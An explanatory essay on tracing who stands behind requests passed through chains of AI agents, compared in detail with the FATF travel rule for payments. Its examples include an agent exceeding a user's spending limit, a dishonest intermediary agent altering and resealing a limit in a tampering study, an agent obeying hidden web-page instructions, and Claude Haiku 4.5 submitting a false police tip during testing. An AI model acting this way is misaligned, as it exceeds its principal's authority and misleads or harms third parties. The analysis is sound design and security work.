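# Carrying Originator Identity Through Chains of Intermediary AI Agents

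## The problem of knowing who stands behind an agent's request

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying for goods. Agents also hand work to other agents, including ones run by other companies. The service that finally acts on a request may then have no reliable way to tell which person or organisation originally made it, or what limits they set. Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, because a payment can pass through several institutions between the sender's account and the recipient's. Regulators require information about the sender to accompany the payment.

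Maria tells her assistant agent to book her a hotel room for at most €900. The assistant passes the task to another company's travel agent, which is also software. The travel agent passes it to a booking agent, which contacts the hotel. Maria is the principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. She is also the task's originator, because her instruction started it. The agents between her and the hotel form a delegation chain. Suppose the hotel receives a request for a room at €1,150. One of the agents has misread, dropped or rewritten the limit, and the hotel has no reason to notice.

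### Agents, protocols and proofs

Agents differ from ordinary software partly in how they receive instructions, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. When Maria books on a hotel's website, she clicks on a particular room at a particular price, and the click clearly records what she agreed to. An agent has to infer what she permits from a sentence, a voice message or a forwarded email. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from the US standards agency NIST, adds that agents decide and act with limited human supervision. When an agent books for Maria, she has therefore approved only her instruction, and she is probably doing something else when the agent makes the reservation.

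A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request for a tool, such as a search function or a reservation system. The program running the model executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and outside data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results across companies and software frameworks. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. The booking agent could use MCP to call the hotel's reservation system as a tool, or A2A to deal with an agent that the hotel runs.

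Either way, it has to show the hotel something. A token is data that a caller attaches to a request to show that it is allowed to make the request. Many tokens, like key cards, work for whoever holds them. A digital signature is a value that a party computes from a message using a private key that it keeps to itself. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Credential is the broader term for anything a party presents to prove a fact about itself, such as a password, a token, or an issuer's signed statement that an agent belongs to a particular company.

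Checking a signed credential establishes where it came from. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. The same is true of agent cards, which A2A agents publish to describe what they can do and how to reach them. Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that a valid signature on a card shows that nobody has tampered with it, but that the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

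### What the hotel can and cannot check

The hotel can find out who is calling. In the 2025 documentation for A2A, the caller identifies itself in the web request that delivers the message, usually with a token. The message itself carries no user or client identity. The hotel checks the token and learns that the booking agent's operator sent the request. If the booking agent also signed the request, the hotel knows that nobody altered it on the way.

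It has no information about the earlier steps. As Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) point out in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, each handover in A2A is a new request, so the intermediary becomes the direct caller of the next agent. The token could in principle identify Maria as well, since A2A allows the authenticated identity to be an end user, a client application or both, but every company in the chain would have to pass her identity along. The reservation will presumably have Maria's name on it, but the booking agent filled that in, so it is weak evidence of who asked for the room.

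Even the caller's identity can be unclear. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the long passwords that programs use with one another. A hotel that receives such a key can tell which company it belongs to, but not which of the company's agents used it.

Establishing what Maria allowed is harder still. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, reports that when one agent delegates to another, no mechanism verifies the first agent's authority, constrains the second or records the handover for audit. MCP requires Maria's application to get her explicit consent before it invokes a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, and the consent is not passed on beyond her assistant. AGNTCY notes that a task in A2A has no field for the operation the caller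 wants. The receiving agent infers it from free text, and services further down the chain cannot check a request against an objective that exists only as prose. Maria's €900 is part of that text, which each agent may reword when it hands over the task.

Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation. That request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person, but the protocol doesn't specify what the person's answer covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The booking agent also first has to recognise that it needs to ask, and it won't if the limit was lost before the task reached it.

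An obvious remedy is to attach the limit to the request in a protected form. Donno and colleagues tested one version of this on a fictional medical claim, which passed with a sealed record of the original authorisation from a client through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurer's agent. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. It missed the case where the researchers added permission to approve the reimbursement to what the patient agent had passed to the hospital agent, because it checked that the expected parties appeared in the expected order but didn't compare each party's permissions with the next's.

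In a separate experiment, the hospital agent itself was dishonest. It held the secret key that the participants shared for making and checking the seal, so it could change a limit of €120 to €9,000 and reseal the record. The altered request passed the checks. The shared key was at fault, since a seal that only the originator could make would have exposed the change. But the recipient was in much the same position as the hotel, because the intermediary calling it was a legitimate participant with valid keys.

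### Why the recipient needs to know

A consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes this as its standard in a review of 89 sources and finds few documented deployments that reliably meet it from end to end. The review argues mainly from the perspective of the person delegating, but the standard also matters to the service at the end of the chain.

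Some of them concern access. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that answers questions about a company's data by passing them to specialist agents. The right answer can depend on who is asking, since "active customer" may mean different things to different teams. A2A had no dedicated place for the user's identity, and a question that reached another agent without it was answered as if a service account had asked. Eon's engineers ended up putting the identity in a field meant for tracking conversations, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. The hotel and Maria's assistant have no such arrangement. A hotel that gives one firm's employees a special rate, or turns away guests under 18, has to decide based on facts about Maria when the caller is somebody else's software.

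A mistake about who is behind a request can cause worse problems than a wrong room rate. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A booking agent with access to many corporate customers' accounts could charge Maria's room to a company she has never worked for, and the request would look to the hotel like any other from that agent.

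A recipient that cannot see past the caller also has trouble telling genuine requests from false ones. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police were unaware of the incident until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been labeled as spam and never sent to an investigator. This case involved a single agent with no chain behind it, yet the police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic chose to tell them, which someone committing fraud would not do.

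The hotel also charged €250 more than Maria allowed, and it is unclear who is liable for the difference. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk and does not assign responsibility when an agent with delegated authority acts outside its mandate. That leaves ordinary contract and agency law, under which liability generally depends on what the principal authorised, or led the other side to believe she had authorised, and the hotel has no evidence of either.

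Reconstructing what happened would also be hard. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) frames the work of investigators after an incident as determining which organisation's system released the exact output and whether the organisation before it in the chain authorised that particular handover. Signed records can help answer both questions, but they cannot show that the output was harmless or that Maria would have accepted a price of €1,150.

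Redress depends on the same information, for both the hotel and Maria. A hotel that has overbooked needs to reach Maria, but it may have only a contact address at the booking agent's operator. Maria may want to cancel or dispute the charge, and she needs to show what she asked for. She would be worse off if the agents had used her own login, a practice engineers call impersonation. South observes that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, so Maria would have little to show that she hadn't picked the €1,150 room herself.

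Hotels have always taken bookings from travel agencies without hearing the guest's instructions. This worked because the hotel knew the agency and usually had a contract with it. If the agency overspent, the client took the matter up with the agency. A hotel can still rely on this arrangement when it knows the booking agent's operator and expects that operator to cover the agent's mistakes. I don't expect Maria's identity to add much in those cases.

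The arrangement weakens when the parties have never dealt with each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A is meant to let agents discover one another and delegate tasks without a human arranging the handover.

Standards bodies have not yet settled how much a recipient should learn about the originator. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE is still taking comments.

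### The parallel with payments

Finance has long had a rule for the corresponding case. Suppose Maria pays the hotel €900 by bank transfer, and her bank has no direct relationship with the hotel's. The money goes through one or more intermediary banks, and the hotel's bank receives it from an institution that has never dealt with Maria. Under the travel rule, information about the originator and the beneficiary must accompany the payment, and each institution along the way has duties in keeping it there. The rule is set out in Recommendation 16 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. People in finance already extend their customer checks to agents under the label "know your agent". Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies on what an institution should ask about an agent: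 "Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

The travel rule covers who sent the money. It is less useful for conveying what the sender allowed, because a bank that receives €900 does not need to know the most Maria was willing to pay, but the hotel does. Banks are also regulated institutions that must identify their customers, while the companies running Maria's travel agent and booking agent may have no such obligation. These differences leave open how far the travel rule can serve as a model for carrying an originator's identity through a chain of AI agents.

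## What the travel rule requires of each institution in a payment chain

The travel rule began as a US regulation. In January 1995 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued rules on the records banks must keep of funds transfers. A companion rule from FinCEN required each bank to pass some of this information to the next institution, so it would travel with the payment. The rule took effect in May 1996 and applies to transfers of $3,000 or more.

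FATF adopted the idea in October 2001, in recommendations against terrorist financing that followed the September 11 attacks. In February 2012 it moved the requirement into its main standards as Recommendation 16 and extended it to information about the beneficiary. In June 2019 it applied the requirement to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), businesses such as crypto exchanges that transfer or hold virtual assets for customers.

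FATF last revised Recommendation 16, the travel rule, on June 18, 2025. The 2012 text covered "wire transfers" and focused on payments started by the institution holding the customer's account. According to FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, payment apps and other companies have since come between customers and their banks, and a bank may no longer see the whole chain. The revised text covers electronic payments by any method. As FATF (2025) announced, it also specifies where a payment chain starts, standardises the information that accompanies larger cross-border payments and requires new checks against fraud and error. Countries have until the end of 2030 to implement it in full.

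The guidance on how to do so is still a draft, as far as public records show. FATF (2026) consulted on it from June 24 to August 21, 2026. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, supported the draft's account of where the chain begins and ends. Febelfin, the Belgian banking federation, was more critical. In *FATF consultatie over aanbeveling 16*, it asked FATF to keep the guidance close to the wording of the standard, particularly on addresses, and to clarify what counts as a "payment or value transfer". The guidance will not be binding even when it is final. Recommendation 16 itself takes legal effect only when countries write it into their own legislation, and FATF assesses how well they have done so.

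### A $1,500 transfer through three institutions

Suppose Maria pays a hotel in Mexico $1,500 by bank transfer. Her bank is in Ireland and has no account with the hotel's bank, so the money goes through a bank in New York. The revised Recommendation 16 would work as follows once all three countries had implemented it.

The payment chain begins with the institution that receives the customer's instruction and ends with the one that holds the beneficiary's account or pays out the cash. Maria's bank is the ordering institution, the New York bank is an intermediary institution, and the hotel's bank is the beneficiary institution. Converting her euros to dollars doesn't by itself end the chain or start another. FATF defines the chain from end to end because a company could otherwise split one international payment into pieces that look domestic. The company might collect money from Maria inside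 Ireland and pay the hotel from an account inside Mexico, and neither country's banks would see a foreign transfer.

Maria's bank has to put her name, account number, address and date of birth into the payment message, along with the hotel's name, account number, country and town. Since the hotel is a company, the message also needs an identifier for it, if one exists. This can be a tax number, a business identifier code, which banks use in payment messages, or a Legal Entity Identifier, which is a code from a public international register. The bank should ask Maria whether the hotel has one, but it has no reason to refuse the payment if the hotel doesn't.

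These details go into separate fields wherever the messaging system allows it, whereas Maria's €900 limit had no field of its own. Separate fields let a bank's software detect a missing date of birth without interpreting a paragraph of text.

The bank must verify the information about Maria and does not have to verify anything about the hotel. It doesn't need to ask for her papers each time she makes a payment, because it checked them when she opened the account. For an existing customer, FATF considers it enough that:

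- the details in the message agree with the bank's own records
- the bank reasonably believes those records are accurate
- the details have a valid format, so that the address, for example, could be a real one.

If Maria were an occasional customer with no account, the bank would have to check her details against reliable, independent sources for that payment. In both cases, the accuracy of the information sent with the payment depends on the first institution's checks. The banks further along receive that information but generally cannot repeat the checks.

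Some customers cannot supply everything on the list. FATF allows a year of birth if the full date is unavailable, and a country and town if the originator has no standard postal address. A bank can also accept a description such as "the yellow house next to the market" if it can link the description to a particular town and verify it through local knowledge. FATF decided against requiring a place of birth because it is harder to verify in some countries. ISO 20022, the messaging standard that payment systems are adopting around the world, currently combines date and place of birth, so FATF plans to have the standard changed.

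Maria's bank must not execute the payment if required information is missing. If she gives only the hotel's name, the bank suspends the payment until she provides the rest. CFATF's *Recommendation 16*, a copy of the rule's earlier text kept by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, contains the same prohibition. The bank must also keep records of the transaction for at least five years.

### What the intermediary does with a gap

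The New York bank has never dealt with Maria or the hotel. Its main duty is to pass on all the required information it received, without alteration. It doesn't verify her address or date of birth, but it must take reasonable measures to notice when such details are missing.

Those measures can be automatic checks on each message as it arrives, or checks on a sample of messages afterwards. Sampling would catch an institution that regularly leaves fields empty, but would let an individual incomplete payment through. Neither method would catch a false address in a plausible format, because the intermediary checks only that the information is complete and relies on the ordering institution to make sure it is true.

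Suppose the message arrives without Maria's date of birth. The New York bank needs a policy, based on risk, for deciding whether to execute, suspend or reject the payment. FATF gives an example of each:

- **Execute** if the gap is minor, or if the originator is low-risk and there is a good explanation, such as a system that cut off part of a long name.
- **Suspend** if the gap raises a concern that further information could settle. The bank can ask the ordering institution for what is missing.
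- **Reject** if the gap creates a material risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. One sign of this is an ordering institution that repeatedly omits information without justification.

The decision depends on the amount, the countries involved and how much risk the intermediary accepts, so two banks could reasonably treat the same message differently. The decision is simpler when a message gives only Maria's year of birth. The standard permits that substitute, so the intermediary should treat the message as complete. FATF strongly encourages supervisors to discourage banks from undermining these substitutes, because a bank that rejected every unusual message would mostly exclude people with poor documents.

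This discretion is a sensible compromise. The ordering institution is flatly prohibited from sending an incomplete message because it can ask its customer for the missing detail. An intermediary has no contact with Maria, and a strict rule would leave legitimate payments stuck over a formatting error. But the discretion also lets an incomplete message reach the end of the chain even if every institution after the first follows the rule.

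Intermediaries also use the information to comply with sanctions. Many institutions had read the older text of Recommendation 16 as requiring them to compare every payment with sanctions lists in real time, which slowed payments down. In 2025, FATF added a footnote clarifying that the recommendation does not prescribe whether or how institutions should screen the information. Banks handling instant payments in the EU, for example, check their own customers against the lists at least once a day and whenever the EU changes a list, instead of screening each transaction.

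### What the hotel's bank checks

The hotel's bank makes similar decisions about missing information. It can ask either of the other two banks for the missing details, and it should raise the matter with any institution that systematically omits information. Unlike the New York bank, it has a customer in the transaction, and it must verify the hotel's identity if it has not already done so. Normally it does this when the hotel opens its account. It keeps this information for at least five years.

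The 2025 revision added another duty, which FATF calls an alignment check. The beneficiary institution has to look for payments going to someone the originator did not intend. Suppose a fraudster sends Maria a copy of the hotel's invoice with a different account number on it. Her payment would name the hotel, but the account would belong to the fraudster. Neither Maria's bank nor the New York bank can easily detect this, because neither knows whose account it is. The bank that holds the account can compare the name in the message with the name in its records. Some payment systems let the sender's bank make this comparison before money moves.

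The institution at each end of the chain thus verifies the identity of its own customer. Maria's bank is responsible for the accuracy of Maria's details in the message, the hotel's bank verifies the hotel, and the New York bank keeps both sets of details together. Police, prosecutors and the national agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions can then obtain the details from any of the three banks.

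### Transfers below $1,000

Countries may require less for payments below a threshold, which can be no higher than $1,000 or €1,000. If Maria sends the hotel a $600 deposit, the message needs only the names and account numbers of both parties. If one of them has no account, the message must carry a unique reference that lets the institution retrieve the complete record of the customer and the transaction. A reference that contains only the date and amount is not enough. Maria's bank doesn't have to verify her details for this payment unless it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

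| | Cross-border, $1,000 or more | Cross-border, below $1,000 | Domestic, if the rest is available within three business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About the originator** | Name, account number, address; date of birth for a person, identifier for a company if one exists | Name, account number | Account number or unique reference |
| **About the beneficiary** | Name, account number, country and town; identifier for a company if one exists | Name, account number | Nothing |
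| **Ordering institution's checks** | Accuracy of originator's details | Only on suspicion | Accuracy of originator's details at $1,000 or more; below that, only on suspicion |
| **Beneficiary institution's checks** | Beneficiary's identity, if not already verified; alignment | None under this rule | None under this rule |

The threshold exists mainly for people who send small amounts, such as migrants supporting their families. Collecting and checking more information makes these payments more expensive, and people without the right documents may lose access to them. The 2012 text let countries demand full originator information even on small incoming transfers. FATF deleted that option in 2025 because it encouraged institutions to collect more than they needed.

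When countries set different thresholds, a payment between them can arrive with required information missing. If the sending country's threshold is $1,000 and the receiving country's is $500, a $600 payment can comply with the sending country's law but lack information the receiving country requires. FATF encourages countries to agree on a threshold with those they exchange many payments with. Where they haven't, it expects institutions to follow the stricter requirement.

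### The same payment under EU and US law

Maria's bank in Ireland is already subject to a version of the rule, the EU's Transfer of Funds Regulation. The EU adopted the first version in 2006 and replaced it in 2015. The current version, Regulation 2023/1113, has applied since December 30, 2024. Its threshold is €1,000, so Maria's $1,500 transfer falls under the fuller requirements.

The EU wrote the regulation before FATF's latest revision, and the two lists of required fields differ. For example, the regulation does not require the hotel's town, and it allows a date and place of birth in place of some other details about Maria. The EU will presumably have to amend it before 2030. The regulation is stricter than FATF's standard on crypto, requiring full information with transfers of any size. It is also more specific about institutions that repeatedly leave out information. A bank that receives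 such payments can begin with warnings and deadlines, but it may also refuse the institution's transfers or end the relationship, and it must report the failures to its supervisor.

The US travel rule doesn't require the New York bank to pass on Maria's details, because $1,500 is below the $3,000 threshold. The bank will probably pass them on anyway, since they are already in the message. In October 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

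For a larger transfer, the US rule requires the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, and the names of the sender's and recipient's institutions. It doesn't require the sender's date of birth. The bank must also pass on whatever recipient information it received with the payment order. A single payment can pass through three countries with different requirements, so only the information that all three require reliably reaches the last institution.

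### Domestic transfers and card purchases

If Maria were paying a hotel in Dublin, her bank could send just her account number, or a unique reference that leads back to her. The bank must be able to provide the rest of her details within three business days if another institution in the chain or a competent authority asks for them. It could do this through a national database or an established channel between banks. If it cannot meet the deadline, it must send her full details with the payment.

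This exception keeps the rule proportionate. When the investigators, the bank and the law that requires it to answer them are all in one country, a number that identifies the right record is nearly as useful as the record itself. FATF's definition treats the European Economic Area as a single country, so a transfer from Ireland to Spain is domestic even though two national authorities may be involved.

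Virtual assets get no such relief, because FATF tells countries to treat every transfer between VASPs as cross-border, even one between customers in the same city. The ordering VASP can send the required information to the beneficiary VASP separately from the transfer, as long as the channel is secure.

Maria would more likely pay the hotel by card, and the requirements for card payments are much lighter, whatever the amount. The card number must accompany the payment, and the names and locations of two institutions must be available on request: the issuer, which provided Maria's card, and the acquirer, which enables the hotel to accept cards. Both belong to a card network with its own rules, and the hotel had to go through customer checks before it could take card payments.

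The exemption covers only purchases of goods and services. If Maria uses her card to add money to a digital wallet she can use to pay other people, the full requirements apply. Adding money to a transit card that pays only for bus rides counts as a purchase.

### Net settlements and batch files

Recommendation 16 requires no originator or beneficiary information for payments that banks make to each other on their own behalf. The exemption also covers net settlement, where institutions offset their customers' payments and transfer only the difference.

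Suppose customers of one money transfer company send $80,000 in a day to customers of another company abroad, and $65,000 goes the other way. The first company then pays the second $15,000. No individual customer is the originator or beneficiary of that payment, so there are no customer details to attach. Each underlying customer transfer must still carry its own customer details between the two companies. The first company must also make sure its bank knows that the $15,000 payment is a net settlement.

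An institution could abuse the exemption by labelling a customer's payment as a settlement. FATF expects supervisors and the institutions at either end to look at what a payment is, regardless of the message format. It does not expect intermediaries to examine what a settlement consists of, and they would have little information with which to do so.

The exception for batch files changes only the format of the required information. A government that pays pensions to thousands of people abroad is the originator of every payment. It can bundle the payments so that each transfer carries only the government's account number or a reference, as long as the accompanying file contains the required details for each payment and the beneficiaries' information is fully traceable in the country where they receive the money. This saves the institution from repeating the government's details thousands of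 times.

Cover payments are not exempt from the travel rule, although they look much like net settlements to the banks in the middle. In a cover payment, Maria's bank sends the payment instruction directly to the hotel's bank and separately moves the money through intermediaries, which see one bank paying another. Unlike the $15,000 settlement, this money belongs to a particular customer's payment, and if cover payments were exempt, the intermediaries would be moving it without knowing for whom.

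For many years, the message that banks commonly used for the second route on SWIFT, the main international network for payment messages, had no fields for the underlying customer. SWIFT introduced a version with those fields in November 2009. Under Recommendation 16, the required information about Maria and the hotel must now accompany both the instruction and the money.

### Systems that cannot carry the information

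A cross-border payment often ends on a domestic payment system, which may be unable to carry a foreign originator's address or date of birth. If technical limitations prevent this information from staying with the payment, the intermediary must record everything it received and keep that record for at least five years. The payment can then go through, and the intermediary can still supply the missing details.

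This exception is practical, since countries with older systems would otherwise be cut off. It is weaker than the normal rule because the beneficiary institution has to notice that information is missing and ask for it, and may already have paid out the money by then. FATF does not prohibit institutions from using a system just because it cannot carry all the data, but it wants interim arrangements to have clear end dates and treats the years to 2030 as the time to upgrade.

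Some payment infrastructures are trying a different approach, in which the operator stores the originator's and beneficiary's details and the message carries only a reference to them. FATF (2026) asked in its consultation how institutions could then still meet their obligations, including monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. It is therefore still unclear whether a reference counts as information that accompanies the payment. The answer would matter outside finance too, because a reference reveals much less about a person to each party that handles it.

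### Who has no duties under the rule

SWIFT handles the messages in many payment chains but has no duties under Recommendation 16. FATF's definition of a financial institution excludes anyone who only provides institutions with messaging or other support for transmitting funds. FATF bases obligations on the activity a company performs, and these providers do not carry out payments for customers. Maria's bank remains responsible for what it sends, whichever network it uses.

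The word "solely" matters because some money transfer companies have an intermediary's duties even though they never receive or control the money. The companies at either end settle separately, but the company in between still has these duties if it receives and passes on the information that accompanies a transfer. A similar rule for AI agents would presumably impose duties on a company whose agent receives and forwards tasks, but not on the publishers of a protocol such as A2A.

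A network that shortens names or lacks a field for the date of birth can prevent every bank on it from complying fully. Because the rule excludes network operators, FATF can only encourage them to provide the fields, avoid cutting off data and set clear rules for participants.

### When the money comes from another institution

One institution may receive Maria's instruction while another holds her money. Suppose she uses a money transfer company's app to send money to Mexico from her bank account, and has no account or stored balance with the company. The company is the ordering institution because it received her instruction. If it gave only its own name, the banks further along the chain would not know that another institution held her account and had carried out the customer checks on her.

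In this case the message must also contain the number of the account the money came from and the name of the bank that holds it. If Maria funds the transfer with a card, the message must instead contain the card number and the issuer's name. FATF treats the card payment to the company and the onward transfer as two separate payment chains, each with its own ordering institution, so without these details nothing in the second chain would link it to the first.

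The requirement covers all cross-border transfers, even those below $1,000. It does not apply if Maria pays in cash, or if she had already deposited the money in an account with the transfer company, which would then have an ongoing relationship with her. ISO 20022 has no dedicated field for the bank the funds came from, and FATF suggests adding one.

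## Who counts as the originator when agents delegate to agents

A bank transfer usually has an obvious originator, because somebody told an institution to move money. When a hotel receives a request from a booking agent, the originator could be Maria, who gave the original instruction, or the company that operates the agent. It could also be the developer of the agent's language model, which may be a separate company, or the particular copy of the agent that sent the request, since the operator may be running thousands of copies at once.

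| Identity | In Maria's booking | What the hotel could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria | Applying a special rate or age limit, reaching her about changes, settling a dispute |
| Operator | The company that runs the booking agent | Sending a bill, making a complaint, blocking further requests |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Reporting a fault that may affect many agents |
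| Software | The model and the way the operator has configured it | Refusing a version with a known flaw |
| Running instance | The copy that handled this booking | Finding the matching entry in the operator's logs |

Otsuka and colleagues draw finer distinctions on the software side. Two companies' agents have the same "model identity" if they use the same trained model, even if one books hotels and the other reviews contracts. Each agent is distinct because of its configuration, which includes the operator's standing instructions and the agent's tools. An attacker can change an agent's behaviour through those instructions without touching the model. A credential for the running instance shows that a trusted process is making the request, but it doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

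None of this identifies Maria. A hotel could know the exact model, configuration and process behind a request without knowing who wanted the room. Otsuka and colleagues treat "delegated identity" separately because it describes what a person or organisation has allowed an agent to do, and any kind of software can carry it.

### Four facts about one booking

The hotel needs more than the right name. It might want to establish who is calling, who originated the task, what that person authorised and what they intended. These are separate facts, although people often treat them as one, and a claim about one can be true when a claim about another is false.

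Suppose the booking agent follows hidden instructions on a web page to reserve a room. The hotel correctly identifies the caller, but Maria never started the task. Now suppose instead that the travel agent's operator uses a copy of the booking company's API key to contact the hotel directly. Maria asked for this room and authorised the price, so the hotel is wrong only about who is calling.

Maria originated the task that led to the €1,150 room, but she didn't authorise that price. Conversely, if she has given her brother permission to spend up to €900 from her travel account, a booking he starts within that limit is authorised even though she didn't originate it.

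Authorisation and intention are the hardest to separate. On a Wednesday, Maria asks for a room "next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week. The assistant books one for two days later at €850. Her words arguably authorised the booking, but it isn't what she meant. She might also have happily paid €1,150 if she had known every cheaper room was taken. A booking at that price would match what she wanted but exceed what she allowed.

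The hotel needs different evidence for each fact. It can check a key to identify the caller. To establish the originator, it needs a statement from someone who has identified Maria. To establish what she authorised, it needs her limits in a form nobody could have altered on the way. No credential can prove what she intended. The hotel could ask her, but South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will start approving them by reflex.

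A safeguard that takes less effort could be modeled on the alignment check in payments, which compares two descriptions of the same recipient. If Maria's request to the hotel contained both a date and a day of the week, a mismatch would reveal an error. This would catch copying mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that produced a consistent request for the wrong week.

### Impersonation and delegation

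How the agent presents itself determines how much an investigator can find out afterwards. In impersonation, the agent uses Maria's own credentials, so the hotel sees only Maria. In delegation, the agent uses its own identity and shows that Maria or an earlier agent gave it authority. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, so that an agent can prove what it is authorized to do and still be distinguished from the user.

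Suppose Maria disputes the €1,150 charge a month later. If the agents impersonated her, the hotel's log shows that Maria's account booked the room at 14:02. Maria, any of the three agents, or a thief with her password could have made that booking. The network address might suggest that the request came from a data centre, but many agents run in the same data centres. To learn more, an investigator would have to ask Maria which assistant she uses, then ask its operator which agent received the task next. The hotel also cannot block one badly behaved agent without locking Maria out of her account.

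With delegation, the log records the booking agent and whoever gave it authority. If the grant includes a spending limit, the investigator can compare that limit with the price. How far back the investigator can trace the booking depends on whom the grant names. Some tokens have separate fields for the user and the acting agent, which is enough when Maria's own assistant contacts the hotel. In a longer chain, the booking agent might show only that the travel agent gave it the job. The investigator then has to ask each company in turn, and can't trace the booking past the first one that kept no records.

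A delegation record doesn't rule out a confused deputy. If the booking agent attached Maria's permission to somebody else's reservation, the log would list the wrong principal even though every signature in it was valid.

Agents can also act under their own identity without naming a principal, as happened at Eon when a question arrived without the user's identity. An investigator can then find the agent but not the person behind it. South notes that the same agent may sometimes work independently and sometimes act for a user. The hotel can't tell which it is doing from the agent's identity, so the agent has to indicate this with each request.

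### What counts as a new instruction

Maria's request may begin as a spoken sentence, become a paragraph that one agent sends to another, and reach the hotel as a structured call to its reservation system. A payment chain similarly continues when a bank converts Maria's euros to dollars. Under FATF's draft guidance, the chain also continues when the money changes form in other ways, such as conversion to a virtual asset, unless the originator gives a new instruction.

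For agents, this would mean that Maria remains the originator no matter how often they reword her request or switch protocols. If she hears that the hotel is full and tells her assistant to try the following weekend, she starts a new chain.

FATF adds that the nature of an instruction doesn't change when a third party conveys it. With a direct debit, the recipient's bank passes the instruction to Maria's bank, using authorisation she gave earlier. She is still the originator, even though an electricity company typically sets an amount she didn't know in advance. This is probably the closest ordinary payments come to an agent acting with some discretion.

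Agents usually have much more discretion than an electricity company, which cannot decide that Maria should pay somebody else. A booking agent may choose the hotel, the room and the cancellation terms. It also writes instructions for the next agent, some of which contain details Maria never mentioned. If these choices and additions made an agent an originator, every agent would be one and the idea would be useless.

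The principle works better for agents in a slightly different form, in which the originator is whoever gave the most recent instruction that was not an attempt to carry out someone else's. The booking agent's message to the hotel is an attempt to carry out the travel agent's request, which was an attempt to carry out Maria's, so Maria is the originator. The hotel has to establish separately whether the agents stayed within her instruction, which is a matter of authorisation.

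### Split tasks and shared agents

If Maria asks her assistant for a weekend away instead of just a hotel room, the assistant might delegate the hotel, train and restaurant bookings to three different agents. She is the originator of all three subtasks, just as a government that sends a thousand pension payments in one batch is the originator of each payment.

Dividing Maria's authority is harder. Otsuka and colleagues say that each handover must narrow the permitted actions and never widen them, a property called attenuation. Suppose Maria set a budget of €900 for the whole weekend, and her assistant passes that limit to each of the three agents. No agent has received more authority than Maria gave, but together they could spend €2,700. The assistant has to divide the budget, or the agents need a shared record of what they have spent. The hotel cannot detect this because the limit it sees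 is genuine.

An agent may also serve several people at once. A booking company's agent does this, but each customer's task is separate, so the company mainly has to avoid mixing them up. Serving several people is harder when they share one task. Maria and two colleagues are planning a trip in a group chat that includes an agent. Maria picks the dates, Daniel sets the budget and Aisha writes "go ahead and book it". South points out that people in such a group may have different permissions and that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

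Aisha's message triggered the booking, but naming only her would be misleading if she had no permission to spend Daniel's budget. If the three are planning a business trip, their employer is best named as the originator, with a record of who decided what. If they are friends on holiday, all three are originators, and the hotel needs to know which of them agreed to pay. FATF's principle is little help here because it refers to a single originator's instruction.

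### Old instructions and employees

In January, Maria tells her assistant to book a room near the office whenever a meeting in Madrid appears in her calendar. In June, a colleague adds a meeting there and the assistant books a room. Maria is still the originator, because the colleague triggered the booking but did not tell anyone to make it.

Her instruction may be out of date, though. She could have changed jobs in March or moved to Madrid. South notes that long tasks can outlast the tokens an agent starts with, so systems need a way to renew them. A renewed token might be dated June even though Maria last thought about the matter in January. To judge how far to rely on her permission, a hotel would need the dates of both the instruction and the token. Standing instructions also let anyone who can add an event to Maria's calendar spend her money, and a record that names her as the originator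 would not show this.

When Maria books a trip for her employer, she gives the instruction, but the employer is the principal and therefore the originator. Similarly, a bank transfer from a company's account carries the company's name, not that of the accounts clerk who approved it. Payment messages can also name an "ultimate debtor", the party for whom the account holder is paying.

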